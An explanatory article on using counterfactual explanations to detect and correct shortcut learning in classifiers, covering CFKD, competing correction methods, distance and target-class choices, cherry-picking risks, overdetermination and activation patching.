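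It is hard to say how much of this is due to shortcuts, because the editor often added more than the prompt described. Two radiologists, one still in training, checked 800 edited X-rays. They found an enlarged heart in 92% of the X-rays where the editor was supposed to add only edema (fluid in the lungs), and in 35–50% of those for each other condition, so a model that reports an enlarged heart in these images is right. The enlarged hearts don't explain why adding edema also changed the scores for hernia, so that change is better evidence of a shortcut.

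The comparison also lacks X-rays that went through the editor without gaining a condition. Both foundation models tended to report edema whatever condition the editor had added, so they may have been reacting to the editing itself. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that edited X-rays may contain changes too subtle for people to see. They tested the models as released, not in a product used at a hospital, where the choice of threshold and the mix of patients would affect how many diagnoses change.

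### True and false counterfactuals

A counterfactual search that starts from the diagnosis doesn't require anyone to name a cue. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) uses such a search to correct models as well as examine them. In its method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), a teacher (a person or another model) judges whether each counterfactual changes the right feature.

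Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, distinguish true counterfactuals from false ones. A true counterfactual flips the prediction by changing a feature that determines the class, while a false one changes a confounding feature that merely accompanies the class. Both are valid because both change the model's prediction. If removing the watermark stops a model from recognizing a horse, the edited picture is a false counterfactual because it still shows a horse.

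CFKD works as follows:

1. Take a training image and choose the other class as the target.
2. Use SCE, the explainer that searches on a smoothed copy of the classifier, to generate a counterfactual that the model puts in the target class.
3. Ask the teacher whether the edited image really belongs to that class.
4. If it doesn't, add it to the training data with its original label. The horse without a watermark goes in as a horse.
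5. After going through the dataset, retrain the model on the enlarged training data.
6. Generate counterfactuals for the validation images, which are held back for choosing between versions of the model, and calculate the feedback accuracy:

feedback accuracy = (counterfactuals the teacher accepts as true) / (all counterfactuals)

The software can repeat the loop several times and keep the version with the highest feedback accuracy. Since the 2023 workshop version, the central idea has been that step 4 supplies images the training data lacks. If nearly every horse image has a watermark, the model has seen few without one, and the loop produces many more. The loop can work even if every horse image has a watermark, whereas methods that give more weight to the rare unmarked images would have none to use.

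The teacher only has to recognize a horse, not mention the watermark, so the method is practical when nobody knows what the shortcut is. For the same reason, the loop can finish and the model can improve without anybody learning what the shortcut was.

In most of the experiments, the teacher was an "oracle", a network trained on a version of the data without the planted correlation. This makes the tests easy to repeat, but someone who had such data could train the model on it instead. For images of small squares, Bender and colleagues also tried a human teacher and a program that checked whether the change was in the relevant part of the image. Both improved the model, though less than the oracle did. With a teacher that answered at random, the model did no better than chance.

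### Five datasets and a foundation model

Bender and colleagues score the models by average group accuracy. They divide the test images into four groups by class and whether the shortcut is present, then average the four accuracies. A model that uses only the shortcut gets two groups right and two wrong, so it scores about 50%.

The table gives these scores in percent. "Random edits" means that a diffusion model altered the training images without regard to what the classifier had learned. The first four tasks had 1,000 images and a correlation of 0.96 between shortcut and label, meaning that 98% of the images followed the pattern.

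| Task | Shortcut | Uncorrected | Random edits | Best other method | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Brightness of the background (planted) | 51.1 | 54.9 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | Tag in the corner (planted) | 51.3 | 63.1 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair | Sex (already correlated, then strengthened) | 72.7 | 72.7 | 77.5 | 79.1 |
| Tumor in tissue | Hospital (real differences, correlation created by selection) | 55.3 | 55.3 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
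| Stage of an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle (natural) | 65.9 | 65.9 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

The follicle images are the most realistic case. They come from tests of whether chemicals harm the ovaries of rats' offspring, which require counting follicles at different stages. A follicle's stage depends on the layers of cells around the egg, but growing follicles also tend to be larger, so a classifier can do well by judging size alone. In the examples that Bender and colleagues show, the counterfactuals changed the follicle's size before the correction and the cells inside it afterwards. The counterfactuals therefore showed a natural shortcut, but the researchers already knew to look for it because they had noticed the problem with size in a preliminary analysis.

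Bender and colleagues also tested UNI, a foundation model for tissue images, on the tumor task. With a simple classifier on top of UNI's unchanged features, CFKD raised the score from 70.6% to 75.2%. When they fine-tuned UNI as well, CFKD raised it from 67.9% to 70.6%. The small network trained from scratch went from 55.3% to 78.7%. UNI started well ahead of that network, but the hospital still affected its predictions. UNI also gained much less from CFKD and finished with a lower score.

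### The 2026 comparison

Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four other correction methods in April 2026. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the network's last layer, on a small set with the same number of images from each group. Group DRO retrains the whole network and gives more weight to the groups it does worst on. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC look for a direction in the network's internal values that corresponds to the shortcut. P-ClArC then removes that direction from the values, while RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to it.

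The experiments used the same five datasets, with two versions of each except the follicle dataset. In the symmetric version, 98% of the images in one class lack the shortcut and 98% of those in the other class have it. In the asymmetric version, half the images in one class have the shortcut, and 98% of those in the other class lack it. The scores are again average group accuracies in percent.

| Setting | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
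|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
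| Tissue, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

CFKD came first in six of the nine settings. This self-described reproducibility study isn't independent, because Bender helped invent CFKD and both authors also worked on the 2025 paper. CFKD's scores are identical to the decimal in the five settings the two papers share, which suggests they come from the same runs. Some of the competitors' scores changed a good deal. DFR's score on the follicles rose from 73.3% to 82.7%, 1.2 points behind CFKD. With about 150 test images in four unequal groups, one or two images could account for that gap.

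The competing methods were also much harder to tune. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, for example, require a choice of network layer, which is usually made by trying many options and keeping the one that does best on validation images. In all settings except the follicles, each rare group had eight training images and only two validation images. Validation accuracy on such a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a single image changes the average group accuracy by 12.5 points. A model that is right about only 30% of a rare group has a 9% chance of getting both validation images right, so a search through dozens of settings may well find one that does so by chance. On the asymmetric blond-hair data, P-ClArC did best on the validation images when applied at the first layer, but best on the test images when applied at the sixth.

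CFKD avoided this problem because it used feedback accuracy, which depends on the teacher rather than on a handful of rare images. But the teacher was again an oracle trained on balanced data, so CFKD received the judgment of a network that had learned without the shortcut, while the other methods received correct labels for the shortcut. Delzer and Bender argue that an expert could replace the oracle, which is plausible for faces but less so for tissue. In fairness, they searched extensively for good settings for P-ClArC and RR-ClArC and ran CFKD mostly with its defaults. But they acknowledge that DFR probably did worse than it could have, because they gave it images that the network had already memorized.

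Delzer and Bender also tried to identify the images containing the shortcut automatically, using Lapuschkin and colleagues' method of clustering heatmaps. The method produced usable labels in only five of the nine settings. It also found cues that nobody had planned, including the background color of the portraits and a black bar on some tissue images, all of them in one class. Auditors hope to find unknown shortcuts like these, but these came from heatmaps rather than counterfactuals, and they did not test whether the classifiers relied on them.

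### Does an improvement confirm the shortcut?

The gains from CFKD are much larger than those from random edits, so something about the selected counterfactuals matters. But the gains don't show that the counterfactuals identified the right cue.

One reason is that the loop treats a counterfactual as false whenever the teacher disagrees with the model, whatever the cause. A horse picture with an invisible adversarial pattern would count as false, because the teacher would still label it a horse. Delzer and Bender accept that the added images can help even if they don't belong to one of the rare groups, since they fill in regions where the model makes mistakes. Extra correctly labeled images in those regions should improve most models, with or without a shortcut.

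In the 2025 experiments, CFKD improved models even when no correlation had been planted. Bender and colleagues take this to mean that it had corrected other, unknown shortcuts, but the gains could equally have come from correcting ordinary mistakes. Hackstein and Bender removed the hospital correlation from the tissue data and trained classifiers with few examples of one class. With 100 examples of the rarer class and 1,000 of the other, CFKD raised the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, from 87.8 to 92.0. On smiling faces, the score rose from 77.6 to 89.6.

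They attribute these gains to shortcuts that arise by chance when examples are scarce. In their simplified calculation, a feature present in half of all images, independently of class, takes the same value in all n examples of the rarer class with probability 2^(1−n). This is 1 in 16 for five examples and less than 1 in 10²⁹ for 100. Such perfect coincidences therefore can't explain the gains, though weaker ones might. The scores alone can't settle this because they don't identify any cue.

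The results on the squares suggest that a correction can work even when the counterfactuals would mislead an auditor. In the paper that introduced SCE, FastDiME's counterfactuals rarely changed the background, although the network relied on it. But when Bender and colleagues replaced SCE with FastDiME in the correction loop, the score on the squares rose from 51.1% to 88.1%. This is a good reason not to treat the improvement as confirmation of what the counterfactuals show, though it isn't proof, because the two papers may have used differently trained networks.

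Counterfactuals can also reveal the correct shortcut without the correction improving accuracy. On the asymmetric tissue data, the shortcut was the color cast that distinguishes the two hospitals, and some counterfactuals visibly changed it. But the correction left average group accuracy at 75.4%, and accuracy on the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender couldn't work out why, partly because judging whether an edited tissue image is realistic takes an expert.

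Correcting a model can introduce a new error while its overall score improves. Cooke and colleagues trained a model on real X-rays together with versions edited by RoentMod, and its AUC rose by 3–19% on two datasets and by 1–11% for five of six conditions on outside data. But RoentMod had added only one condition to each edited X-ray, and the new model tended to miss a condition when another was present. The model's scores also changed less when RoentMod added unrelated conditions, but this may be partly because it had learned to recognize RoentMod's edits during training.

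Checking whether the corrected model still uses the cue gives better evidence. Accuracy in the groups where the shortcut gives the wrong answer is more informative than average accuracy. For the symmetric squares, accuracy in the worst group rose from 1.8% to 88.3%. Each image is defined mainly by two brightness values, so Delzer and Bender could also plot the network's answer for every combination. The plots showed that the answer depended almost entirely on the background before the correction and almost entirely on the square afterwards.

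For the faces with a tag, the correction raised accuracy in the worst group from 7.3% to 51.2%, so the model still got about half of that group wrong. The average score can't show whether the tag still causes these errors. One could test this by painting over the tag in real photographs and counting how often the model's answer changes, both before and after the correction.

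## Which counterfactual is reported when many are equally good?

If a face classifier uses both the smile and a tag in the corner of the image, editing either one may change its answer. A counterfactual search often returns only one of these edits, and the auditor counts only that one. Artelt and Hammer call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event, and note that it isn't clear which counterfactual to select.

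In practice, the choice often depends on details of the search. Different random starting points can lead to different local minima, a classifier with ten classes has nine possible target classes, and two reasonable distance measures can rank the same candidates differently.

### Five students and three distances

The law-school example from the 2017 paper shows how much the reported counterfactual depends on the choice of distance. The small network predicts first-year grades on a scale where 0 is average, and Wachter and colleagues looked for the nearest input with a predicted score of 0. They measured distance by the sum of squared changes (unweighted L2), the same sum adjusted for how much each feature varies (weighted L2), and the L1 distance with MAD weights.

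The dataset codes race as 0 for white and 1 for black. The search at first treated race as an ordinary number and returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. Wachter and colleagues therefore ran it twice per student, with race fixed at 0 and then at 1, and kept the closer counterfactual. The table gives each student's grade average and exam score, followed by the values in the counterfactuals.

| Student | Predicted score | Original | Unweighted L2 | Weighted L2 | Weighted L1 |
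|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, white | 0.17 | 3.1, 39.0 | 1.5, 38.4 | 3.0, 34.0 | 3.1, 34.0 |
| 2, white | 0.54 | 3.7, 48.0 | −1.6, 45.9 | 3.5, 33.1 | 3.7, 32.4 |
| 3, black | −0.77 | 3.3, 28.0 | 5.3, 28.9, white | 3.4, 33.4, white | 3.3, 33.5, white |
| 4, black | −0.83 | 2.4, 28.5 | 4.8, 29.4, white | 2.6, 35.7, white | 2.4, 35.8, white |
| 5, white | −0.57 | 2.7, 18.3 | 8.4, 20.6 | 2.9, 34.1 | 2.7, 34.9 |

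Unweighted L2 produces counterfactuals with grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 4. It gives a one-point change in grade average the same weight as a one-point change in exam score, although exam scores vary far more. Both L2 distances change the grade average for all five students. Weighted L1 leaves it unchanged, altering only the exam score for the three white students, and the exam score and race for the two black students.

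The count for race looks steadier, at two out of five under every distance. When the search treated race as a number, the counts were five, five and four out of five. But working out how much race matters to the network shows that even the steady count of two is fragile.

Under weighted L1, lowering student 1's exam score by 5 points takes the prediction from 0.17 to 0, so each point changes the prediction by about 0.034. The results for students 2 and 5 give nearly the same figure. If student 3 were white, the exam score of 28 would be 5.5 points too low for a prediction of 0, so the prediction would be about −0.19. The actual prediction is −0.77, so being black lowers this student's prediction by about 0.58, the equivalent of 17 exam points. The same calculation for student 4 also gives 0.58.

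Student 2 is white and has a predicted score of 0.54. Changing only this student's race should lower the prediction to about −0.04, which is almost exactly average. Under unweighted L2, that counterfactual would be at a squared distance of about 1, while the published one, with its grade average of −1.6, is at more than 30. When race could take any value, the search found a similar counterfactual, with race at 0.9 and the grade average and exam score almost unchanged. The published counterfactual is therefore probably not the nearest one, perhaps because a run got stuck in a local minimum. If the nearest one replaced it, the count under unweighted L2 would be three out of five, including a white student.

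Under L1, the number of counterfactuals that change race depends on how much a change of race adds to the distance, even though the network stays the same. If it adds the equivalent of less than about 14 exam points, race should change for students 2, 3 and 4. Between 14 and 17 points, race changes only for the two black students. Above 17, it changes for nobody, and the black students' counterfactuals have exam scores above 50 instead.

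The MAD formula can't set the weight for a change in race. In a yes-or-no column, the median absolute deviation is zero unless the two values are equally common, so the formula would divide by zero. Someone has to choose the weight instead, and the same would be true of a column that records whether a photograph has a watermark.

### When does a change of race show dependence?

Wachter and colleagues concluded that a counterfactual that changes race is evidence of dependence on race, but one that leaves race unchanged isn't evidence of independence. For example, all three published counterfactuals for Student 2 leave the student white, although changing race alone would have been almost enough.

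The first half holds only if the change was necessary. It was necessary if the search minimizes only distance and finds the nearest counterfactual, but a search that stops at the first input that works may have changed race unnecessarily.

An auditor can check this by restoring the person's original race in the counterfactual, keeping the other changes, and rerunning the model. If the counterfactual's prediction stays the same, the change of race was unnecessary. If it doesn't, race affects the prediction, at least for someone with the counterfactual's other values. For student 3, that means someone with an exam score of 33.5 rather than the student's actual 28.

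Even a necessary change may reflect a tiny effect. For a linear model under L2 distance, the formula Pawelczyk and colleagues derived changes every feature in proportion to its weight. If race is treated as an ordinary number, it changes for every person unless its weight is exactly zero. A count of five out of five would then show that the model uses race, but not whether race is worth 17 exam points or a hundredth of a point.

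A counterfactual can also change a decision without showing that the original value was necessary for it. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* gives the example of a classifier that decides where to take a friend. On a freezing day, it sends a friend who likes reading to the cinema. It would choose the mountains if she liked skiing, but it would still choose the cinema if she liked climbing. Liking skiing is therefore enough to change the decision, but liking reading isn't a necessary reason for it. The paper proves that no method can return an explanation for every input and also guarantee that each one is a necessary reason. Nearly all existing methods look for new values that are enough to change the decision.

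When a dataset records race only as black or white, changing it from black always means changing it to white. When a cue has more than two values, the result can depend on which replacement is chosen. Suppose a counterfactual changes an X-ray's hospital code from A to C and the diagnosis changes. The model distinguishes between A and C, but the diagnosis might have stayed the same with any of eight other hospitals. An auditor who reports that "being from hospital A" caused the diagnosis would be claiming more than the counterfactual shows.

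### What a varied set costs

One response to having many counterfactuals is to return several. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiCE, the generator from the breast-cancer comparison, for this purpose. It searches for k counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ at once by minimizing

(1/k) Σᵢ loss(f(cᵢ), y′) + (λ₁/k) Σᵢ d(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

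The first term falls as the counterfactuals get the desired output, and the second is their average distance from the original input. The last term rewards variety. K is a table with one row and one column per counterfactual, and its entries are

Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + d(cᵢ, cⱼ))

The determinant det(K) is a single number computed from this table. For two counterfactuals a distance d apart, it is 1 − 1/(1 + d)², which is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as d grows. Mothilal and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.5 and λ₂ to 1 after trying different values.

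An invented example shows how this can reduce minimality. The nearest counterfactual changes only income and is at distance 1, while another changes only education and is at distance 3. Under an L1 distance they are 4 apart, because they change different features. If both are valid and the loss is zero, returning the nearest one twice gives a total of 0.5 × 1 − 0 = 0.5. Returning one of each gives a lower total, 0.5 × 2 − 0.96 = 0.04, so DiCE selects the varied pair. It would still select such a pair if the second counterfactual were nearly five times as far away as the first.

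Mothilal and colleagues found the same trade-off, with the varied sets lying farther from the original inputs. But running the ordinary search repeatedly from random starting points gave little variety. As they requested more counterfactuals, a smaller share of the results were both valid and different from one another. When they requested ten per person on bail data, most of the results were duplicates or invalid. On income and loan data, the results hardly differed in their categorical features, such as occupation or marital status.

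The varied sets are a better way to find candidate cues, but a change of race or sex in them is weaker evidence of a shortcut. DiCE doesn't return the nearest counterfactual, so the ones it returns may include unnecessary changes. A clean-up step undoes small changes as long as the prediction stays changed, but it only works on continuous features such as age and working hours, so an unnecessary change of sex would remain.

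In one published example, the model puts an unmarried 22-year-old woman with a high-school education in the lower income class. DiCE returned four counterfactuals for her. Three did not change her sex, and the fourth made her a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. The other changes in the fourth might have been enough without the change of sex, and running the model once more with her sex unchanged would show whether they were. An auditor who pools such sets also has to decide whether to count changes of sex per counterfactual, which gives one in four here, or per person, which gives one out of one.

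A generator's settings don't always matter this much. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) used DiCE's counterfactuals to score each feature's importance, and repeated this with different weights on diversity. The scores from any two versions had a correlation above 0.96 on every dataset. This suggests that the diversity weight has little effect on these scores, but varying it doesn't test the choice of distance or the clean-up step.

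### The choice of target class

A refused applicant has only one other possible decision, but an image classifier may have ten classes or a thousand, and any class other than the current one could be the counterfactual's target. Kareem, Bosman and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of target affects the search in *Does Target Class Matter?* They used nine networks, six trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and three on small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10), and tried to turn images into every other class.

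The comparison covers five methods. Alibi-CF is roughly the 2017 search, and Alibi-Proto-CF also favors results close to a typical member of the target class. Min-Edit, C-Min-Edit and PIECE all search through an image generator, and PIECE also looks for features of the original image that would be unusual in the target class. The table gives the percentage of attempts that reached their target and the percentage of images for which at least one attempt did.

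| Method | Digits, all targets | Digits, at least one | Photographs, all targets | Photographs, at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibi-CF | 60.6 | 76.6 | 91.7 | 100.0 |
| Alibi-Proto-CF | 67.2 | 100.0 | 65.8 | 100.0 |
| Min-Edit | 61.7 | 97.6 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| C-Min-Edit | 68.7 | 98.8 | 99.3 | 100.0 |
| PIECE | 27.2 | 78.8 | 75.5 | 99.0 |

A test that accepts any target can therefore make a method look far more reliable than it is. Success also depended on the pair of classes and the direction of the change. PIECE turned a 4 into a 9 in 57% of attempts, a 9 into a 4 in 33%, and a 7 into a 6 in only 9%. Some of these failures happened because the search ran out of time. Without the timeouts, the rates for 4 to 9 and 7 to 6 rise to 78% and 17%, so the gap remains. Kareem and colleagues also found bugs in the original code.

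This affects pooling because the missing counterfactuals aren't a random sample. A pool of PIECE's results would contain many 4s turned into 9s and few 7s turned into 6s, so a cue that separates 7s from 6s would rarely appear. Kareem and colleagues measured success, size and realism but not which features changed, so their study doesn't show how large this effect is.

The choice of target class can determine whether a counterfactual shows the shortcut cue. Suppose a classifier of ten animals treats a watermark as a sign of a horse. Adding the watermark to a zebra image helps the search only if the target is "horse". If the search can choose any other class, it might turn nearly every zebra into a donkey, and the auditor would never see a watermark added.

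Choosing the most realistic counterfactual doesn't settle which one to report either, because measures of realism disagree. In the pairs of measures that Kareem and colleagues plotted, rank correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.26.

### Different methods, seeds and models

Counterfactual methods can disagree even with the same model, input and target. Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024) studied this problem in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives a simple example, in which ten counterfactual algorithms produced widely varying explanations for one applicant in an Australian credit dataset.

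When several counterfactuals are almost equally good, the choice of distance measure can determine which one is reported. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) invented a woman whose loan application a model refuses, and listed five valid counterfactuals. The one that changes the fewest features raises her income by €3,000 and changes her gender to male. The one at the smallest Euclidean distance, after scaling each feature to run from 0 to 1, raises her income by €1,000, gives her a permanent job and makes her one year older. Their Euclidean distances are 1.044 and 1.025, so a difference of less than 2% decides whether gender appears in the explanation.

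Hinns and colleagues also measured how much chance affects the search. They used a variant of DiCE that replaces one randomly chosen feature with a value from another person's row, then tries two features, and so on until the prediction changes. For the same 500 people, they varied the random seed of the search 50 times and the seed used to train the model 50 times. The average number of changed features varied more with the search's seed than with the model's. Variants of DiCE differed even more, in both distance and realism.

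They then repeated all the runs with changes to sensitive features forbidden. In 25 of 100 paired runs, the restricted search changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted one. The restriction can't create smaller counterfactuals, but it can lead the search to a smaller one first, and this variant stops at the first one it finds. The size of the changes is therefore a poor guide to whether the search was allowed to change someone's sex. Whoever chooses among such counterfactuals can make an unfair model look fair. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) warned about this kind of unchecked power in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*.

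Equally accurate models can also have different counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Multiplicity and Their Use in Computational Argumentation* (2025) points out that it then isn't obvious how to determine a counterfactual. This is easier for an auditor than for someone advising applicants, because the auditor is usually asking about one particular model, but the answer may not hold for that model's replacement. The two horse classifiers that Lapuschkin and colleagues compared had almost the same average precision, but only one relied on the watermark. If a developer retrains a model, the audit therefore has to be repeated even if the accuracy hasn't changed. Since the seed used in the search can matter more than the seed used to train the model, a difference between two audits isn't enough to show that the models differ.

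### What more samples can't fix

Pooling counterfactuals from more inputs reduces sampling error, but it doesn't remove the search's bias toward features that add little distance when changed. Suppose an auditor computes counterfactuals for 10,000 black students like the two in the law-school example, using a distance that counts a change of race as equal to 18 exam points. None of the counterfactuals would change race, and the exact 95% confidence interval for the share that do would run from 0 to about 0.04%. This would look like very strong evidence that the network doesn't use race, even though being black would still lower each student's prediction by as much as losing about 17 exam points.

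For the same reason, changing a shortcut can add a lot of distance. If the distance grows with each pixel changed, removing a large watermark may add more than many small changes elsewhere (with L1 distance, pixels of equal weight tie). A low count for the shortcut may then mean only that another change had a smaller distance.

Repeating the search with several distance measures helps, especially if they vary the penalty for changing the suspected cue. If race changes in three of five counterfactuals, then in two, then in none as the penalty rises, the result depends on the penalty. If race still changes under a very high penalty, the other features can't easily make up for it, which is strong evidence that race matters a great deal. The auditor should also try every target class and several seeds. Hinns and colleagues recommend fixing the settings and seeds in advance, because otherwise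 auditors who hope to find a shortcut, or companies that hope to hide one, can try many and report the ones they like.

Using several methods helps too, as long as the auditor keeps all the results. *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals* (2024) runs nine methods and uses several criteria to select one explanation. Selecting only one suits an applicant who wants clear advice, but an auditor who does this could discard the one counterfactual that reveals the shortcut.

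Separate counts for each group can show a pattern that isn't visible in the total. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024), an overview, describes PreCoF, a method that compares how often each attribute changes in the counterfactuals of different groups. PreCoF also trains a model without the sensitive attribute to find which other attributes still affect the groups differently. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* (2023) covers models that don't receive the sensitive feature, and uses separate classifiers to infer it. The inferred gender flipped in a much higher share of counterfactuals for women than for men. In the law-school example, a comparison by group would correctly show that race changes for every black student and no white one, but someone could still wrongly conclude that race doesn't affect the white students' predictions.

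The most useful check is to report every flip instead of only the nearest one. Hinns and Martens's frequency tables already do this, so they count a watermark even when editing the grass would flip the prediction with a smaller change. But editing one feature at a time, as their program does with regions, misses both cues when either is enough on its own for the same answer. It can also miss a large effect that doesn't move the prediction across the decision boundary. Changing only race for the five students would drop the predictions for students 1 and 2, who are both white, below average. The two black students' predictions would rise but stay below average, so a count of flips would miss the effect on them.

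The auditor should therefore record how far the score moves as well as whether the class changes. By the estimate above, changing only race would move each of the five predictions by about 0.58, including those for the three white students whose published counterfactuals did not change race.

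## When do the changes misdescribe how the model works?

A counterfactual search uses only a model's inputs and outputs, because even the gradient it follows only measures how the output changes with the input. So if two models return the same output for every input, the same search with the same settings gives the same counterfactuals for both, no matter how differently they compute the output.

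Such pairs are easy to construct. If one network multiplies its input by 2 in the first layer and by 3 in the second, and another multiplies it by 0.001 and then by 6,000, both compute 6x. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out the full set of equivalent solutions for two-layer linear networks like these and proved that the values in the middle layer can be almost anything. In one example, they chose weights that made the middle-layer values form an elephant when plotted, and the network still did its task as well as possible.

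Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two networks that draw the same skull. Each takes the position of a pixel and returns its color. Users of the website Picbreeder had evolved the first by repeatedly choosing images they liked, and Kumar and colleagues trained the second to reproduce its image. In the first, the left-right symmetry of the face appears in the early layers, and changing a single weight can open the mouth. In the second, the two halves match only in the final output, and changing a weight distorts the whole face.

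The difference affects what these networks draw only when somebody alters them. Adding 0.01 to the first weight turns 6x into 6.03x in one of the small networks and into 66x in the other. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) retrained skull networks of both kinds on the mouth region alone, toward an open mouth and back, 30 times. The evolved network kept the rest of the face intact, while the trained one gradually corrupted it. When the new target was an arbitrary X painted on one side, both got much worse. So two horse classifiers with identical counterfactuals today may have different ones after more training.

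The difference also matters when two models agree only on the tested inputs, and an audit can't establish any wider agreement. Lehman and Stanley built a network by hand that computes the absolute value of any number, and trained others on examples from a limited interval. The trained networks matched the function on that interval but didn't continue it systematically outside.

### When either of two cues is enough

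Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "horse" if it contains a watermark or the shape of a horse. An auditor tests the classifier on 1,000 horse photographs, and it labels them all correctly.

| Cues in the photograph | Photographs | Does removing the watermark flip the prediction? | Smallest change that flips it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear shape only | 900 | No watermark to remove | Remove the shape |
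| Watermark and clear shape | 90 | No | Remove both |
| Watermark only | 10 | Yes | Remove the watermark |

Adding a watermark to a photograph of a zebra makes the classifier label it "horse" every time. But removing the watermarks from the photographs that have them flips only 10 predictions, which is 1% of all the photographs and 10% of the marked ones. A Counterfactual Frequency table would report these percentages, which make the watermark look unimportant.

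In the 90 photographs with both cues, either cue is enough for the output, so removing just one changes nothing. This is called overdetermination. The 10% removal rate therefore depends on the photographs as much as on the classifier. If the horse were hard to make out in 50 of the 100 marked photographs, the same classifier would have a removal rate of 50%. A low rate on clear photographs is weak evidence that the watermark won't matter on unclear ones.

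A removal test shows whether a cue was necessary for a prediction, and an insertion test shows whether it is sufficient for one. Four simple classifiers show why an audit needs both tests:

| The classifier answers "horse" if the photograph has | Removing the watermark from a clear, marked horse | Adding the watermark to a zebra |
|---|---|---|
| A watermark | Flips | Flips |
| A watermark or a horse shape | No change | Flips |
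| A watermark and a horse shape | Flips | No change |
| A horse shape | No change | No change |

An auditor who tests only removal can't tell the second classifier from the last, which has no shortcut. If the auditor tests only insertion, the third classifier also seems to have no shortcut, although it fails on every unmarked horse.

The FastDiME results for chest drains fit the second row fairly well, since inserting a drain changed the classifier's confidence much more than removing one. But part of such a gap can come from measuring confidence as a probability. Suppose a horse classifier starts at −3, adds 6 for a watermark and 6 for a horse shape, and converts the total t into a probability using 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Removing the watermark from a clear picture of a horse lowers the total from 9 to 3, but the probability falls only from 0.9999 to 0.953. Adding the watermark to a picture of a zebra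 raises the total from −3 to 3 and the probability from 0.047 to 0.953. The watermark changes the total by 6 in both cases, so an auditor who can see the total should record it as well as the probability.

A counterfactual search that may change both features works better here than removing one feature at a time. It has to remove both cues from the 90 photographs that contain them, so it changes the watermark in all 100 marked photographs instead of 10. If the auditor then puts the watermark back into one of those 90 counterfactuals, the prediction returns to "horse", which is in effect an insertion test. If the search started from zebras with "horse" as the target, it would add a watermark every time, as long as that counts as a smaller change than drawing a horse.

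However, the search may not find the double change. A program that tries one edit at a time and keeps those that help would keep none. Trying every combination soon takes a lot of computation, because a picture with ten regions has 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations in all.

### Which cue did the model use?

Philosophers knew about this problem long before anyone applied counterfactuals to neural networks. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses a version of the Suzy example in which Billy throws a rock at the bottle at the same time. Either rock alone would have shattered the bottle, so it would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, and by the simple counterfactual test neither throw was a cause. Mueller argues that researchers who study networks by changing one part at a time will systematically miss redundant causes for the same reason.

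In a related case, called preemption, Suzy's rock hits the bottle first, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy clearly broke the bottle, but it would have broken without her, so the test gives the same wrong answer.

Preemption also shows what counterfactuals can't reveal about the horse classifier. It could work in any of these ways:

- It looks for a watermark, and checks the shape only if there isn't one.
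- It looks for a horse shape, and checks for a watermark only if there isn't one.
- It checks for both at once.

All three versions give the same label to every possible photograph, so they have the same counterfactuals. But on the 90 photographs with both cues, the first version uses only the watermark and the second uses only the shape. The statement "The model recognized this horse by its watermark" is therefore true of the first version but not the second, and an auditor can't tell which version they have by changing the photograph.

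### Making the change inside the network

To distinguish these versions, researchers have to look at what happens between input and output. The closest equivalent of a counterfactual there is activation patching, which replaces some of a network's internal values with values from another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome":

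1. Choose a second prompt that differs only in the fact of interest, such as "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its internal values.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite the values of one component with the saved ones.
4. Measure how far the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" have moved.
5. Repeat this for the other components.

If patching a component moves the answer toward "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. This result depends heavily on the second prompt. If the second prompt were an Italian translation of the Colosseum prompt, the same procedure would show where the model represents the prompt's language instead.

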